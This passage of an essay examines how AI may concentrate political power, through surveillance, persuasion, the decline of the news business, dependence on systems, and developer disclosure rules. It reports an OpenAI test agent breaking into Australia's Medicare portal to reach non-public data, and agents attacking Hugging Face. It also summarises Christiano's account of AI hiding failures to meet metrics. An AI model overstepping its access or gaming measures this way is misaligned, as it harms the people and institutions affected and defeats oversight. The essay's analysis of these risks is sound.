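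Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. They also measure unrest from news reports, so they may overestimate the effect of surveillance on protest if it discourages reporting too. In November 2022 people protested against Covid lockdowns in many Chinese cities, including some of the most heavily watched in the world. Police used phone records and cameras to trace some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Protest was still possible despite the surveillance, and it may have helped end the restrictions, along with the spread of the virus and the damage to the economy.

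Surveillance may also change how rulers treat people who never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu (2021) studied the spread of an earlier Chinese system for sharing police data. After it reached an area, the authorities arrested more political activists and provided fewer public services. Xu argues that a government that cannot identify its opponents has to keep the whole population reasonably content, whereas one that can identify them only has to arrest them. If he is right, better surveillance removes some of the incentive dictators still have to keep their people content.

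### Persuasion

An official who can persuade voters that he was not to blame for a harm has less reason to fear an election. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people change minds on political issues. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders had cash incentives. The competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

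| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | Extra points by which AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems did better mainly because they could write more. They answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, people changed their views more when they heard more claims, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which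 persuaders had been inaccurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, most of the effect had worn off. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had become too small to detect. The difference in donations had also disappeared. If one voter in ten had such a conversation, a lasting shift of 1.9 points would move average opinion by only about 0.2 points. Campaigns would also find it hard to hold people's attention for 14 minutes without paying them. But the effects of repeated conversations might add up, and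 many people already talk to chatbots every week.

Persuasive AI does not obviously favour rulers over their critics. A small tenants' group could use the same system as a ministry, and a critic with good evidence would have plenty of claims to make. Hackenburg and colleagues identify two ways power might still become more concentrated. The richest campaigns may have the best systems, and the companies that build them may decide which positions the systems will argue for. Researchers have observed the AI's advantage in written conversation, but its effect on whether voters hold governments responsible is still a forecast.

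### News

Publishers earn money from advertisements and subscriptions when people visit their sites, but an AI answer can give readers the main facts without a visit. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Google disputed the method, and the comparison is imperfect because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than for others.

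Publishers' own figures also show that visits to news sites from Google searches fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, according to the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026*. Changes to search rankings and readers' move to video probably account for some of the fall.

AI assistants also misreport the news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists at 22 public broadcasters to check about 3,000 answers from four assistants. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often with sources. The assistants have changed since then, so their error rate may be different today.

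Studies of newspapers that closed for reasons other than AI suggest what citizens could lose if AI weakens the press. *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) found that American local governments paid between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points more to borrow after a local newspaper closed. Gao, Lee and Murphy attribute this to weaker scrutiny, since public wages and deficits rose too. On $100 million of debt, an extra 0.1 points costs taxpayers $100,000 a year. *Do Newspapers Matter?* (Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido, 2013) found that after the *Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007, fewer people ran for local office in the Kentucky suburbs that had relied on it most, fewer people voted, and incumbents became more likely to win. Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido studied one paper in one area, and they warn that their estimates are imprecise.

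Small papers are the most exposed, because they have little to sell to AI companies. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024 that the *Journal* said could be worth more than $250 million over five years. A local weekly, like the one in Detroit that publicized Michigan's false fraud findings, is unlikely to get a comparable sum.

The United States has lost more than a third of its newspapers since 2005, mostly before chatbots existed, because advertisers moved online. AI may also help the remaining reporters search thousands of documents, and it may inform readers. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI system increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. But an AI assistant can only summarize a story that somebody has reported. Researchers have observed the fall in visits and the harm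 from closures, but nobody has yet shown that AI closed newspapers and that officials behaved worse as a result.

### Harm without force

People may also lose control of AI systems that nobody forces on them. In his influential essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI makes measurable goals easier to achieve but helps much less with goals people can't measure. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and raise the public's sense of security. At first, this would mean preventing crime. Eventually, it might be easier to hide failures and discourage people from complaining, and the numbers would look just as good.

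In Christiano's account of the future, this happens in companies and governments at once. People sense that something is wrong, but the systems are too complicated for them to say what, and each proposed reform threatens somebody who benefits from them. No single event shows everyone that they have lost control. Institutions have survived earlier optimization tools, though perhaps only because people understood those tools well enough to correct them.

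Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade (2023) update Scott more directly in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*. They use "high-tech modernism" to mean organizing social, economic and political life with machine learning. Old bureaucracies put people into named categories, such as veteran or widow, whose members knew they belonged and could organize to change how the state treated them. An algorithm may sort people into thousands of unnamed groups that change every week. Somebody who pays more for insurance because of such a group does not know who else is in it, whereas the people who received Robodebt letters could at least compare them.

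Farrell and Fourcade also argue that these systems make their results look like the free expression of people's wishes. A video feed learns from what people watch and then influences what they watch next. Critics therefore struggle to identify a planner to blame, because the company can reply that users chose everything themselves.

Dependence on a system can have some of the effects that Scott attributes to authoritarian power. People who need the system to get paid, see a doctor or run a business will follow its rules without any threat from the police. A government that lacks the staff to take over the system's work may be unable to switch it off, even if voters demand it.

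Britain's Post Office scandal came close to this in a democracy. From 1999 the people who ran local post offices had to use Horizon, accounting software that sometimes showed money missing when none was. Their contracts made them repay the difference, and courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, mostly in cases the Post Office brought itself. The post office managers depended on Horizon, and each was told that nobody else had trouble with it. The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported the problem in 2009, the High Court found in 2019 that the software was faulty, and Parliament overturned the convictions in 2024, a quarter of a century after the managers had to start using it. But their dependence on the software was only part of the cause, because the prosecutions relied on the ordinary coercive power of the courts.

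Dependence alone doesn't silence people. Post office managers could talk to reporters, form an association and sue, and they eventually won, whereas Chinese villagers who complained in 1959 risked a beating. By itself, dependence is therefore more likely to cause lasting injustice and waste than mass death. The danger would be greater if people relied on one system for food, medicine or power and had no alternative, as with China's communal kitchens.

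Sudden failures are less worrying. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Nobody had forced these organizations to use its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, and most customers recovered within days, because everyone could see the failure and knew who had caused it.

### The Medicare portal

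When a harmful AI system belongs to a private company, the government may not know what has happened. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, when the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian parliament later published nearly 100 pages of emails and messages about the case, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day.

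OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health research agency, the agent turned to the portal and found a way to run its own instructions on the server. It read internal program files, settings and general Medicare data that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
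|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email, nearly 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
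| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review | 144 |

Once the government knew, it acted fairly quickly. It closed the portal in five days, and an OpenAI executive apologized to members of parliament within four weeks. Most of the delay came earlier, when only OpenAI could have known about the breach. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find it, then waited four more before writing to an address meant for tips from the public.

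Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia "might not have discovered" the breach without the email. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed old tests after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. The review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than US$500,000 a day. No regulator or newspaper could have done this review, because only OpenAI had the records.

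Publicity changed OpenAI's behaviour. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company began monitoring models in real time during tests and warned the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised to notify anyone affected immediately and said it would support mandatory reporting. Democratic feedback therefore gave OpenAI an effective incentive to change within weeks, once the company had supplied the information.

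The breach was an easy test of disclosure because Australians care a great deal about Medicare, the culprit was a famous foreign company, and the government had little to lose by admitting the problem. Even so, Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published its review's recommendations but not its findings, and the emails became public only after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. A company would have much more reason to stay quiet about an agent that had done serious damage.

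### Rules for AI developers

Existing laws would probably not have made OpenAI tell Australia sooner. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But it defines these mainly by deaths, injuries and the risk of catastrophe, and the Medicare breach caused none of these. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Under both laws, developers report to the jurisdiction's own regulators, so neither law guarantees that a victim in another country will hear of a breach.

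Companies also set rules for themselves. By September 2026, according to news reports that an Australian official quoted, OpenAI had promised to disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready for publication and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. OpenAI could change these deadlines without asking anyone.

Australia now plans binding rules. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting by a deadline, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report on time would receive some protection from penalties. The government has not settled the deadline, and legislation is not due until 2027.

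A deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach would have saved at most four of the twelve weeks in the Medicare case. It could also discourage companies from looking, since a company that never checks its records won't find breaches it has to report. Rules would also have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep the records for outside inspectors.

The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that any of this can work. He argues that the law works by judging and punishing legal persons, but an autonomous AI system is not a person, cannot be said to intend anything, and does not fear punishment. He thinks authoritarian governments are as helpless against it as democracies are.

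Veitch is right that nobody can usefully punish an AI agent, but a law can punish the company that runs it. The Australian government is considering an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system, which would not depend on what the system intended. Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent their staff or representatives from bribing foreign officials. Veitch's argument is stronger for AI that no identifiable company controls, such as software that runs on a network of computers around the world. In the Medicare case, by contrast, HeadTopics reports that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

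### AI as normal technology

The best case against these worries is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies take longer to build reliable products from it, and organizations take longer still to change how they work. Factory owners needed about forty years to gain much from electric power, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

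If they are right, states will need human taxpayers, officials and soldiers for decades, and courts and parliaments will have time to adapt. The fading effects of AI persuasion also fit their view, since a striking experimental result became a small one in ordinary life. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that they fear exactly this kind of slow loss of influence, but a slow loss leaves more elections in which to reverse it.

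Slow adoption gives less protection against the developers. The agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so no Australian had needed to adopt it. Governments can also act faster than factories when they do not care about doing a task well. DOGE, for example, used ChatGPT to sort grants within weeks of arriving.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject most predictions of a sudden takeover by superhuman machines. They therefore list the decline of the free press, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about how far and how fast AI will advance.

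Democracy was declining before current AI existed. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2023* counted 42 countries becoming more autocratic at the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, compared with 13 in 2002. Their leaders mostly used older methods, such as packing courts, changing election rules and taking over the media. In Hungary, businessmen close to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán bought news outlets and in 2018 gave more than 400 of them to a single foundation. AI cannot have caused most of this decline, although social media recommendation systems, an older kind of AI, may have contributed.

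The earlier decline makes AI's effect harder to measure, since a country that becomes less free after buying surveillance software may already have been heading that way. The decline also affects where AI is likely to do the most harm, because the countries most likely to buy facial recognition from China after unrest were those whose citizens already had the fewest other ways to object.
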